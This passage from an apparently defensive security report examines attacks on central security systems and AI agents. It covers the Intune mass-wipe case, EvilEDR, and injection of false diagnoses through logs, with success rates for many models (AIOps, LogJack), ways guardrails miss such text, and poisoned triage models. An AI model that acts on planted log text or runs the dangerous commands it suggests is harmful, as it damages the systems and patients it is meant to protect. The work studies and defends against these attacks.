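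Intune is a conventional management system with no AI core, and people configure it and give its orders. The attack is therefore no evidence about how well an AI core judges or how easily an attacker could mislead one. Its lessons for an AI core concern what happens after a decision: one authority controlled every enrolled device, the agents carried out any valid order, and the orders took effect faster than staff could react. If the anonymous source is right, the attacker wiped about 440 devices a minute on average. At that rate, an attacker could wipe all 10,000 devices in the hospital group in about 23 minutes.

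A person logged in to an EDR console can usually do much more than the core does by itself. The fact that none of the vendors discussed earlier lists wiping among its automatic actions is therefore little reason to think security products are safer in this respect than management systems. Research on EDR products shows fairly precisely how much a logged-in person can do.

### EvilEDR: security software under an attacker's control

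*EvilEDR* (Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2025) studied what an attacker could do as the operator of an EDR system. The attacker already has administrator rights on one machine. Without taking over the company's EDR product, the attacker gets a trial licence or free version of a different one and installs its agent beside the company's own. The new agent then takes orders from a server that the attacker controls. The attack exploits no software flaw, because the agent works as its maker designed it to, but under the attacker's direction.

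The researchers tested four products, with these results:

| What the attacker could do | Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | Elastic Defend | Sophos EDR | Trend Micro Apex One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands with the highest system rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut the machine off from the company's network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collect data on users, programs and connections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
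| Resist removal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace the malware protection built into Windows | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run the attacker's own scripts through a built-in function | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Upload files to the machine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Copy files off the machine with a built-in function | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extract the protected files that hold Windows password data | Yes | No | No | No |

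Isolation is the most troubling entry because it turns a defensive action against the defenders. The isolated machine could reach only the attacker's server, so the company's EDR console showed it as offline, and staff could easily have assumed that someone had switched it off. EDR agents also resist removal so that intruders can't uninstall them. Here that protection stopped the company's own staff, who might have to reinstall Windows to get rid of the agent.

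To see whether the company's defences would notice, the researchers tested 12 pairings, with each product defending against each of the other three. They followed the steps of a 2023 industry test based on Turla, an espionage group. No defending product raised an alert when the second agent was installed or when it restarted with the machine. Defenders noticed email being copied out only in the three pairings where the attacker used Sophos. However, they detected well-known attack tools run through the second agent, and they caught a keylogger about as often as they would have without the second agent. The method therefore hides the attacker's control of the machine better than it hides the attacker's later actions.

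All four products gave their operator a live console that runs any command with the highest rights on the machine, including commands that destroy its data. An attacker with a stolen login to a hospital's EDR console could do roughly what the Stryker attacker did, even though the product has no wipe button.

The other finding is more reassuring. The team originally tried to redirect a company's existing agents to its own server, but the products' integrity checks kept it from fully succeeding. It did find a flaw that disabled one product's tamper protection. One team's failure doesn't prove that the connection between agent and core is safe, but it suggests that attackers will find the console's logins an easier target.

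Most of the proposed remedies are ordinary good practice. Companies should deny local administrator rights to normal users, allow only approved software to run, and block connections to EDR vendors they don't use. They should also treat every EDR agent except their own as hostile, and the paper supplies rules for detecting the drivers and processes of other products. It proposes that vendors make their agents block the installation of a second EDR product until the security team approves it, and that they check more strictly who gets a trial licence. The researchers concede that a capable attacker could pass those checks by posing as a real company. Of the two vendors that had replied by January 2025, one rated the problem as low severity.

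These measures deal with a rival core, but they don't help if an attacker logs in to the company's own core, because that core is on the approved list.

### CISA's remedies

CISA recommends three measures, based on guidance Microsoft published days after the attack, and says the principles apply to other endpoint management systems as well as Intune.

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its holder's job requires. Microsoft (2026) advises limiting both the actions an administrator can take and the devices they can take them on. If the hospital group has ten sites with 1,000 devices each, a help-desk account might be able to wipe office laptops at one site and nothing else. A thief with that account could wipe several hundred laptops but couldn't affect the medication server. Microsoft also suggests granting high privileges only on request and for a limited time, so that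 a stolen account lacks them most of the day.

This measure takes little effort and reduces the damage from most thefts, but someone still needs the right to manage everything. If the reported sequence at Stryker is correct, the attacker gained that right directly by creating a Global Administrator account.

Phishing-resistant login helps prevent the theft of administrators' credentials. A password or texted code works for anyone who types it in, so a fake login page can collect it and use it on the real page seconds later. With a phishing-resistant method, a security key or the user's device holds a secret and uses it only to respond to the genuine site, so the fake page gets nothing it can reuse. But after login, the browser keeps a token, a small piece of data that proves the user has logged in, and malware on the administrator's computer can steal the token. Microsoft therefore advises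 separate, more tightly secured workstations for administrators and a plan for responding to stolen tokens.

The third measure is approval by a second administrator, which Microsoft calls Multi Admin Approval. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, one administrator requests a protected change and gives a reason, and a different administrator from a designated group approves or rejects it. Intune carries out an approved change only after the first administrator confirms it. Nobody, including Global Administrators, can approve their own request. An organisation can protect wipes, scripts, changes to administrators' roles and several other types of change. Health-ISAC, the health sector's organisation for sharing threat information, recommends in its *Best Practices* (2026) a second approver by default for all destructive commands.

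Reinhard (2026) reports in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* that until June 2026 the rule applied only to changes made on behalf of a logged-in person. A program using its own account could make protected changes without approval, and so could a thief with that account's credentials. Microsoft has closed this gap, but customers can exempt particular programs so that automated work doesn't stop. A second administrator has to approve each exemption. After that, the exempt program's account bypasses the rule, and Reinhard advises guarding that account like an administrator's.

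Approval also takes time. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* lists delay, faulty configuration and a badly chosen group of approvers among the risks. Intune doesn't notify approvers of a new request, so the requester has to contact one, and the request expires after three days if nobody acts on it. This delay is tolerable for a wipe, which is seldom urgent, but far too long for containment, which took about two minutes in Microsoft's QNET example. A second approval therefore suits actions that are destructive and rare, and the core needs other limits on the actions it takes by itself.

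The approver also has to make a real decision. Since April 2026, Intune has offered a preview feature in which an AI agent gives risk-based recommendations on proposed scripts in the approval screen, according to Microsoft (2026). This may help a busy administrator notice a dangerous script. But if administrators get used to accepting the recommendations, an attacker can largely defeat the second check by writing a script that looks harmless to the agent.

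### The arithmetic of a second approval

Suppose the hospital group has ten administrator accounts, each with an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If any one account can order a wipe, the attacker needs only one of the ten. The chance that all ten stay safe is 0.98^10, or 81.7%, so the chance that at least one is stolen is 18.3%.

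If a wipe needs approval from two accounts, an attacker must steal at least two of the ten. The chance that exactly one is stolen is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or 16.7%. Subtracting this from the 18.3% chance that at least one is stolen leaves a 1.6% chance that two or more are. The second approval cuts the risk by a factor of about eleven, even if nobody protects their login any better.

The gain disappears if a single account can create administrators. An attacker who steals that account can create another, request the wipe with the first and approve it with the second. This satisfies the approval rule, but the risk is back to 18.3%. The same happens if one account can switch off the rule or add a program to the list of exemptions.

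Limiting these powers to fewer people recovers part of the gain. If only two of the ten accounts can create administrators, the attacker needs either one of those two or any two of the other eight. The first has a probability of 4.0%, and the second adds about 1.0%, counting only the cases where both powerful accounts are safe. The total of 5.0% is much lower than 18.3% but still three times the 1.6% that the rule seems to give, and the two powerful accounts contribute most of it.

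Intune covers part of this problem. Changes to the approval rules always need a second administrator's approval, as Reinhard notes, and a customer can require the same for changes to Intune's own roles. But the approvers belong to a security group in Entra, Microsoft's separate system for accounts and logins. An attacker with enough rights in Entra may be able to create an account, add it to the approvers' group and use it to give the second approval, without changing any Intune rule. If BleepingComputer's source is right that the Stryker attacker could create a Global Administrator, a rule requiring approval for wipes might only have delayed the attack. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues that CISA's advice hardens administrative access but leaves a wider architectural problem, and that organisations should protect Intune as strictly as the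 identity system itself. This is sound, but Intune's approval process also depends on control over accounts in Entra.

The calculation also assumes that thefts are independent, and they often aren't. One phishing campaign may catch several administrators, or two may log in from the same infected workstation. If a single event has a 1% chance each year of exposing all ten accounts, the risk with second approval rises from 1.6% to 2.6%. So the approvers should use different workstations, and ideally one of them should be from outside the IT team.

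### Signed instructions and protected keys

A signature reliably keeps out false orders only if it covers more than the command. If the core signs only the word "wipe", an attacker who records one genuine order can send it to every other machine, or to the same machine again next month. The signed order should name the device, carry an expiry time and include a number that the agent accepts only once.

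Such a signature may stop an attacker who controls part of the network or a server that relays messages, if the signing key is kept elsewhere, but not an attacker at the console.

The key is safest in a hardware security module, a device that signs data with the key but never releases it, so an attacker who breaks into the core can't copy the key. This matters most after the attack, because an attacker who has been removed from the core can no longer sign orders. With a copied key, they could keep sending valid orders from anywhere until the hospital had replaced the corresponding verification key on 10,000 devices, some of them switched off or in use in intensive care. Orders signed before the attacker was removed remain valid until they expire, which is another reason for short expiry times.

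While the attacker is inside, however, the module signs whatever the core submits, so an attack like the one on Stryker would wipe every device even though the key stays secret.

A stronger arrangement is for each agent to require two signatures before a wipe, one from the core and one from a key that a second administrator holds on a separate device. Intune checks for approval on its own servers, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in such a server might skip the check. If each agent checks both signatures, controlling the server isn't enough. The weak point is then how agents learn which keys to trust. If the core can send them a new approver's key on its own authority, so can an attacker who controls the core, and a single stolen account is enough again. Software updates create the same weakness, because an agent altered by a malicious update can skip any check.

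### Limits on devices per order

Another defence limits how many devices an attacker could affect after gaining the power to give valid orders. Workspace ONE UEM, an endpoint management system that VMware developed and Omnissa now sells, has such a setting. In VMware's example, once more than 10 devices have been wiped within 20 minutes, the system holds further wipes until an administrator has checked them. Omnissa explains that the wipes before the threshold still go through.

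At the speed reported for Stryker, 440 devices a minute, an attacker would reach the threshold in under two seconds, and the company would lose about ten devices instead of 80,000. An attacker who knew the limit could stay just below it, but ten wipes every 20 minutes is only 720 a day. At that rate, wiping all the hospital group's devices would take two weeks, and staff would notice on the first morning.

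The limit does much less if the attacker chooses targets well. Ten devices are enough for the attacker to wipe the medication server and the workstations in intensive care. The hospital should set the limit for those devices at zero, so that wiping even one needs a second person.

A single limit for all actions would also obstruct the core's real work. If ransomware is spreading through 2,000 machines, a core that may isolate only ten of them leaves 1,990 connected. VMware therefore recommends different maximums for different actions, with a high one for status requests, which do little harm, and a much lower one for wipes. Isolation falls between the two, and no number is right for every case, because a limit high enough never to interfere with a real emergency will also let an attacker isolate thousands of healthy machines.

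Who can lift the limit matters as much as how high it is set. In Workspace ONE, an administrator with access to the wipe log can approve the wipes on hold, so an attacker with that account could release them. An individual agent can't enforce the limit, because it receives only its own orders and has no record of those sent to other devices. A separate component has to count the orders, and it must be one that every order passes through and that the core's administrators can't reconfigure alone. It could also check whether an order makes sense for the device, but even a simple count would have caught the wipes at Stryker.

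## Manipulation through telemetry: when the core is intact but misled

An attacker who can't steal an administrator's login may still get the core to give a harmful order, or to withhold a necessary one, by influencing the telemetry it reads.

### Why security data is hostile input

Outsiders write much of what a defender records. When someone tries to log in to the hospital group's website, the server records the username they typed, even if no such user exists. It also records the web address they requested and the browser name sent with the request, and a visitor can set both to almost any text. Outsiders can also choose the text of many of the domain names that machines look up. Defenders need these fields because an odd username or address is often the first sign of an attack.

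*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) explains that security logs deliver an attacker's prompt injection to the core automatically, because they exist to record hostile traffic. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page, by contrast, has to hope that the victim's model will read the page. With logs, one request can carry both the break-in attempt and the text meant to make the core overlook it. Decoys, the fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, add to the exposure. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that a decoy that accepts uploads lets intruders write anything they like where a defender is certain to look.

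Some hostile text comes from outside the organisation's own systems. Many cores look up suspicious addresses in shared threat databases, some of which accept reports from the public. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis et al., 2026) describes an attacker who reports an address and hides instructions in its description. The text does nothing until a core looks up that address, which may be much later.

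Telemetry injection means causing a system to record attacker-chosen content in data that the core will later read. In log forgery, an older technique, an attacker exploits careless formatting to create false entries or cut off real ones. An injected entry can instead be accurate, such as a record of a username that someone really did type, so checks on the log's format or integrity find nothing wrong.

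### Four ways to mislead a core

An attacker may want to hide an attack. An intruder at the hospital group could copy patient records at the same hour and speed as the nightly backup, so that the core detects nothing unusual. An attacker may also fake an attack so that the core's response does the damage, as in the earlier example of the reception-desk computer that makes the medication server look infected.

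If the core learns from data, an attacker can corrupt its training examples so that the core makes mistakes later. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a security team that replaces its alert-sorting model with a fine-tuned version because it scores better on a security benchmark. The new model has a hidden bias in how it handles one user's alerts. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this, since those alerts are a tiny share of the total.

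If the core contains a language model, the attacker can also write text that the model takes as guidance. Such text can hide or fake an attack. Unlike false numbers alone, it can also suggest actions that no playbook contains.

### Earlier attacks on automated systems

Attackers could mislead central systems well before language models. *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2015) examines networks in which one controller sets how every switch forwards traffic. The controller builds its map of the network from messages that the switches pass on. If traffic with a server's hardware address arrives at a new point, the controller records that the server has moved. An attacker who controls one machine can send traffic under the server's address, and the controller then directs the server's visitors to the attacker. The attacker can also fake a link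 between two switches, so that traffic is lost or passes through a machine that reads it.

All eight controllers the team examined had these weaknesses. The team assumed that the connection between switches and controller was encrypted, but encryption didn't help because the switches accurately reported what they had received. The team's proposed defence, TopoGuard, accepts a claimed move only if the conditions for a genuine move hold before and after it.

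Faked evidence can also make security software destroy what it protects. The software recognises much malware by its signature, a short sequence of bytes taken from earlier samples. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) reduced signatures to a few characters and sent them to servers as ordinary input. A web server wrote the characters to its log, and Microsoft Defender classified the log as malware and deleted it. When they registered on a website under a name containing the signature, Defender deleted the site's entire database. Kaspersky's product for Linux had the same flaws, but products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which relied on machine learning, did not.

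Microsoft issued fixes in April and December 2023, and the researchers got around both. A 2024 talk, *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, reported that the second fix made Defender trust files with a certain layout, so real malware with that layout escaped detection. Microsoft replied that its approach struck a good balance, and pointed to a setting that makes Defender quarantine files by default. In these tests the software on the machine made the decision, not a central core, but the same risk applies to a core because anyone who can fake the trigger for an automatic response can cause that response.

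Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, misled a defender while it was learning. They trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on a network of ten machines. The defender saw counts of events such as file transfers and failed requests, and could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network. To mislead it, the attacker added normal-looking activity from machines it already controlled. The defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the target data most of the time. The experiment was small, and some defenders trained without deception also did badly, so it is evidence that the attack can work, but it doesn't show how often it would.

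Burbano's work-in-progress paper, *WIP*, analyses how an attacker who has partly compromised an automated defender could steer it. Both studies assume an attacker already inside the network. Language models made a similar attack possible from outside.

### The AIOps attack

AIOps (AI for IT operations) uses AI to find and repair faults in computer systems. An AIOps agent reads telemetry, diagnoses the fault, and proposes a repair or carries it out. A defensive core follows the same loop but looks for intruders instead of faults.

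In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked such agents as an outsider who has no login and can use only what the target offers to the public. The attacker doesn't know which model the agent runs on, which fields the system records, or whether a person approves repairs.

The attacker first learns what they can from outside, such as which web server software the target uses. They choose a change that would weaken the system, then write a short text that gives a plausible cause for a fault and recommends the change as the repair. Next they send requests that will fail, with this text in the fields visitors control. Developers usually log failures in detail for debugging, so failed requests are more likely than successful ones to carry the text into the telemetry. The failures also raise an alert, which starts the agent. The agent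 investigates the errors, finds the attacker's explanation among them, and adopts it.

The researchers tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two language models and three harmful changes, running each of the 36 configurations five times. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 runs, where success meant that the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted. A separate language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

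The attack worked in 96% of runs with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Agent design made almost no difference. Downgrading a service to a version with known flaws succeeded most often, in 93% of runs, perhaps because engineers often roll back software after a fault. Adding an untrusted software source and weakening a security setting each succeeded in 88% of runs.

The application mattered more, with the attack succeeding in 97% of runs on a social network and 82% on a hotel-booking site. The hotel site recorded only the web addresses of requests, and the standard encoding of addresses garbled the attacker's text. Recording less outside text therefore gives only a little protection.

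The attacker doesn't have to raise an alert either. When an agent started on a schedule and looked for problems by itself, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs, even with the agent design and model that had been hardest to fool.

However, the test applications had no real fault, only the errors that the attacker caused. In a real outage, the agent might find the actual cause first. The researchers expect the attack to work in security operations too, but they didn't test it there. A security core might be harder to fool, since it already looks for attackers and a burst of failed requests is an obvious sign of one.

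### Why a false diagnosis worked better than a command

The researchers also tried ordinary prompt injection, which openly tells the model to drop its task and do something else. They took ten standard openings from public sources, added the harmful change to each, and ran each three times on the configuration that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded. In 54% of runs the agent recognised the text as malicious and often proposed countermeasures, and in 43% it ignored the text. There were only about 30 runs, but the difference from 90% is too large to be chance.

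An open command conflicts with the agent's task, and developers have trained models to notice such conflicts. But an agent assigned to find a cause and a repair can accept a false diagnosis that supplies both without departing from its original instructions. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that satisfy the letter of their goal, because here the attacker adds the shortcut on purpose.

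Agents tend to settle on a diagnosis too early even when nobody is attacking them. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair live systems, found that every agent it examined treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault, even when it was only background noise. In several cases the agent had found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the diagnosis. Agents that checked their own conclusions often recovered. This suggests that testing a diagnosis before acting on it would help, although a false diagnosis with matching symptoms may pass a simple test.

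### LogJack: results on newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were old models by the time the AIOps paper appeared. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, some of them much newer. Each acted as an assistant for debugging cloud systems, with tools to read records and run commands. The test system intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

Shah wrote 32 attack texts and placed them in realistic error logs, build reports and similar records. Shah tested each model on each text five times, for 160 trials per model. Ten harmless records served as a control. The table shows how often each model ran the planted command word for word, and how often it ran any dangerous command. The last column gives results for models told to investigate but not to carry out repairs.

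| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records | Recognised the attack | Ran the planted command when told not to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% | 0.6% |
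| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% | 0% |

The choice of model matters, since the differences between models are far larger than chance would produce. But the first column alone is misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, yet it ran another dangerous command in 19.4% of trials with hostile records and in none with harmless ones, so the hostile text evidently influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on hostile ones, which suggests a general readiness to act more than an effect of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a text as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and ran the rest.

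Disguised instructions again worked better than open ones. GPT-4o did not follow text labeled as an override in any of five trials, but in all five it followed text that looked like a repair step from the company's own procedures. Devstral's stated reason for a harmful command was that the logs documented the solution.

GPT-4o is the only model in both studies. The AIOps attack succeeded against it in 96% of runs, but it ran LogJack's planted commands in only 52.5%. LogJack counts an attack as successful only if the model runs the exact command, while the AIOps study accepts any equivalent repair. The AIOps attacker also tailors the text to the target and causes errors that match the text. A low score on LogJack is therefore only weak evidence that a model would resist the AIOps attack.

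Telling the models not to repair anything cut the attack's success rate to almost zero for every model except Llama. This is a simple way to protect a core that only investigates, but it doesn't suit a core that has to act to contain attacks.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested still newer models against prompt injection in general, without a focus on telemetry. Indirect attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro in 60.0% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 40.4% and GPT-5.4 in 35.9%, but against Claude Opus in only 4.0% and Claude Sonnet in 5.5%. The most effective texts were written to look as if they came from internal systems or other sources that the agent had learned to trust. The labs have since released stronger models, and these results don't show how those would perform.

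Even a 4% success rate may be too high for a core that reads millions of log entries. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that rejects a text once will probably reject it again, and each failure gives defenders a chance to notice. But an outsider can vary the text and try again with almost no effort.

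### Poisoning the Watchtower: misleading a core that only advises

A language model that cannot run commands can still do harm if staff or other software rely on its judgement. Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o mini three common security tasks: labelling a log entry as harmless or malicious, summarising an incident, and recommending a response. For each test, they generated 200 log entries and added hostile text to the 120 that recorded real attack types.

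The study compared four kinds of text and four levels of defence. The table gives the share of attacks that the model labelled harmless, left out or played down in its summary, or advised staff to ignore. The first figure in each cell is the share without any defence. The second is the share with the defence that worked best on average, which marks log fields as untrusted data and restricts the model to a few fixed answers.

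| Type of hostile text | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to ignore instructions | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim to be from the security team | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitation of the log's own structure, with a false verdict | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Order disguised as encoded text | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

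The overall average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with the strongest one. This average makes the defence look more effective than it is, because it includes two kinds of text that hardly ever work. A sensible attacker would use the other two kinds, which still succeeded in 10% to 38% of cases against the strongest defence.

Restricting the model to fixed answers limits what it can write but does not ensure that its answers are correct. For false claims of authority, labelling was safer with the simpler defence of only marking fields as untrusted, which let 15% of the claims through, compared with 33% when answers were restricted.

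The study tested one small model on artificial logs, so its exact percentages are weak evidence about current products. Its ranking of techniques is better evidence because the other two studies also found that direct orders mostly fail and that text that looks like part of the defender's own work often succeeds. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run networks, includes the same disguises, including fake approvals and fake messages from a security authority. It also tests the risk that an agent wrongly dismisses a security alert.

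### How well guardrails detected the attacks

A guardrail is a separate filter that inspects a model's inputs or outputs. Guardrails that look for hostile text in telemetry have had very uneven results.

| Guardrail | What the researchers tested it on | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | False diagnoses from the AIOps attack | 0% |
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | False diagnoses from the AIOps attack | 0% |
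| DataSentinel | False diagnoses from the AIOps attack | 15% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | LogJack's attack texts | 1 of 32 |
| Google Model Armor | LogJack's attack texts | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | LogJack's attack texts | 1 of 32 |
| NeMo Guardrails | Known jailbreak texts placed in log lines | 94.5% |

Amazon's guardrail, which Shah also tried, didn't inspect the results of an agent's tools, so it didn't check the logs. The other guardrails in that study did detect the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. Timestamps, service names and error codes seem to make an instruction look like routine operational content.

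*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports the one good result in the table. A mid-sized open model recognised only 25% of hostile log lines unaided. With NeMo Guardrails, which uses extra model calls to check each input and answer, it recognised 94.5% and wrongly flagged only one of 1,000 harmless lines. But most of the hostile lines came from public collections of jailbreaks, which ask a model for forbidden content. They are much easier to recognise than a plausible diagnosis, so the result doesn't contradict the failures in the rest of the table.

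The checks also raised the median response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds on the team's single computer. A faster version, in which a small model decided which lines needed a full check, took 0.18 seconds but detected only 58%. The researchers advise using the system with human approval or with a delay. They also restrict the model to a short list of actions and check each one, which limits the harm an undetected attack can do.

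### The limits of human review

Human approval is the usual safeguard against an unreliable core, but an approver sees the case largely as the core presents it. In the AIOps tests, agents often added true details to the false diagnosis. One agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker's text hadn't mentioned, and cited it as the reason for the errors. An engineer who checked the version number would find it correct. Pasquini and colleagues argue that such details make the recommendation more convincing because they are specific, correct and not public.

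A misleading summary may be even harder to catch. When Pandey and Bhujang used text that imitated the log's structure, the undefended model produced a misleading summary in 96% of cases but almost never called the attack harmless outright. Instead, it left the attack out or described it mildly. A reviewer would have no wrong verdict to dispute, and software that only looked for one would miss the problem.

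None of these studies showed real staff a recommendation from a misled core, so nobody has measured how often reviewers would approve one. Some would surely notice that a proposed downgrade makes no sense. But the core exists because staff can't read all the telemetry, and a reviewer with dozens of proposals to review in a shift will seldom check the raw logs.

The best improvement would be to show where each claim comes from. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific log fields behind any verdict that activity is harmless, and that it never advise inaction without evidence that software can check. The same rule would expose many false diagnoses. If the screen showed that the only support for a downgrade was a username typed by an anonymous visitor, the reviewer could reject it without much expertise. The interface has to label the source itself, because a misled model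 might describe it wrongly.

Approval does not stop attacks that the core dismisses, because the reviewer never sees them. Staff can check a random sample of dismissed alerts against the raw logs. If they check 5% and the attacker needs the core to dismiss ten alerts, the chance that at least one falls in the sample is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Checking 20% would raise it to 89% but take four times the work. The check may also come hours after the attack.

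Good records help staff find out afterwards what misled the core. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that split diagnosis into four logged stages, so engineers could identify the stage that failed and rerun the work from there with a correction.

### AIOpsShield: removing outside text

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the agent reads the telemetry, AIOpsShield removes everything an outsider could have written, without trying to identify which text is hostile.

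Before the agent is deployed, AIOpsShield sends requests to every part of the application that it can find, with a unique marker in each field that a user controls. It then searches the telemetry for the markers, which show where an outsider could insert text. For each entry that contains a marker, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed parts from the user's part. This stage uses no text from outsiders, so an attacker can't influence the templates.

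During operation, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces any text supplied by a user with a neutral label. If a visitor types a false diagnosis as a username and the login fails, the agent sees a failed login by "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed many times. Staff can still read the original logs.

The researchers repeated all their attacks against agents with this protection, and none succeeded. This is stronger evidence than a similar score for a detector would be, because the attacker's text never reaches the model, so rewording it doesn't help.

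The defence also seemed to have little effect on the agent's ability to find faults. On 12 fault-finding tasks, run three times each, the agent succeeded 18 times without AIOpsShield and 17 times with it. But the agent failed every run of five of these tasks both with and without the defence, so those tasks couldn't show any loss in performance. All 12 tasks involved either a wrongly configured network port or a missing database user, and neither fault had anything to do with what visitors typed.

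### Whether AIOpsShield would work in security

AIOpsShield depends on three conditions, and a defensive core meets them less well than an AIOps agent does.

Templates only work if the defender knows the log formats in advance. A company that runs one web application has the source code and can list what the application records. The hospital group's core collects telemetry from office software, network equipment and medical devices from many suppliers, whose code the hospital can't inspect. An update to any of them can change a log format and make its template useless. The researchers also concede that some telemetry may have too little structure for a template, and they recommend checking automatically generated templates by hand. The three test applications needed between 12 and 132 templates each, so a large organisation might need many thousands.

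The templates must also cover every place where outside text can enter, because a single gap may be enough for an attacker who finds it. The automated search finds only what its requests trigger, so it may miss an error message that appears once a year. Defenders have the advantage of knowing their own systems better than an outsider does. But a security core also reads email, file names from removable drives and entries from public threat databases, and a website scan would test none of these.

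The third condition, that the agent can do its job without the outsiders' text, is the hardest to meet because in security work that text may be the evidence. The table shows what would happen to some common signs of attack in the hospital group if the core received only labels.

| Sign of an attack | What the core would see | Could it still detect the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 failed logins to one account | 300 failures for User#12 | Yes, from the count |
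| 40 machines contacting the same unknown domain | 40 contacts with Domain#7 | Yes, from the pattern |
| A web address that contains a database attack | A request for Address#31 | No |
| An email that imitates the payroll department | Subject#5 from Sender#9 | No |
| A domain name that closely resembles the hospital's own | Domain#18 | No |

The labels preserve how often an event happened and which machines were involved, but they remove its content. AIOpsShield would therefore suit a core that mainly looks for unusual volumes and patterns, but it would deprive a core that has to judge content of the information it needs.

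A partial solution is to apply fixed rules to the original text and pass only the findings to the core. The core would then receive the finding that Address#31 matched a known type of database attack, but not the address. Gazani and colleagues built something similar. Their filter moves suspected injections into a separate field, removes the instructions and keeps the surrounding details. It also shows the attempt to analysts, since trying to mislead the core is a sign of an attack. However, the filter looks for known patterns, and a false diagnosis in ordinary language may match none of them. Their second layer uses a language model to check the alert, and models have proved unreliable at recognising such text.

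Fixed rules still miss new kinds of attack, and to detect those, some model has to read what the attacker wrote. The hospital could give this job to a separate model that has no power to act and can answer only with a category, such as "probable phishing". An attacker who misled this model could hide an attack or invent one, but couldn't suggest a repair of their own. The results for GPT-4o mini suggest that a weak model would be misled fairly often, so the core would still need rules that limit what it can do in response to a wrong answer.

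AIOpsShield also leaves in place every field that outsiders can't write through the public interface, such as the machine's name, the time and the program that produced the log entry. This is reasonable as long as the machine that writes the log hasn't been compromised, but an intruder who controls it can falsify those fields too.

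## Manipulation through compromised edge agents

An intruder with full control of a machine may also take over its edge agent and send the core false reports under the agent's valid identity. In the log attacks described above, a defender could in principle find and remove the outsider's text, but that defence does not work here because the organisation's own software produces the entire report.

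An attacker who captures one agent can then use the core to affect other machines. In the hospital group, a captured agent has power only over its own device. But if it falsely reports that the medication server is attacking it, the core may isolate the server, which the attacker might have had no other way to reach. If the agent reports a harmless file as malware and the core shares such findings, all 10,000 agents may block that file.

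An uncompromised agent can also pass on false information. A language-model agent that summarises email may repeat a claim from a hostile message, and the core then receives the claim as the agent's own finding. *PropGuard* (2026), a defence for groups of language-model agents, distinguishes an agent that is the source of an attack from one that has adopted a neighbour's message or a corrupted tool's output. Removing an agent of the second kind does not remove the source of the attack.

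An attacker can sometimes deceive the core by forging an agent's messages, without capturing the agent. In March 2022, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Defender that let attackers forge information passing between the agent and the central service (Microsoft, 2022). The company knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. SC Media reports other research in which Defender's servers ignored the authentication data sent with messages. An attacker who knew a machine's and a customer's ID numbers could upload false telemetry or forge the machine's isolation status. The core might then treat the machine as safely isolated while an intruder was still using its network connection.

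### Control-flow hijacking

The best measurements of this route come from general-purpose systems of language-model agents, not from security products. In many of these systems, the core corresponds to a central agent called the orchestrator, which gives work to specialised subagents and uses their replies to decide what to do next.

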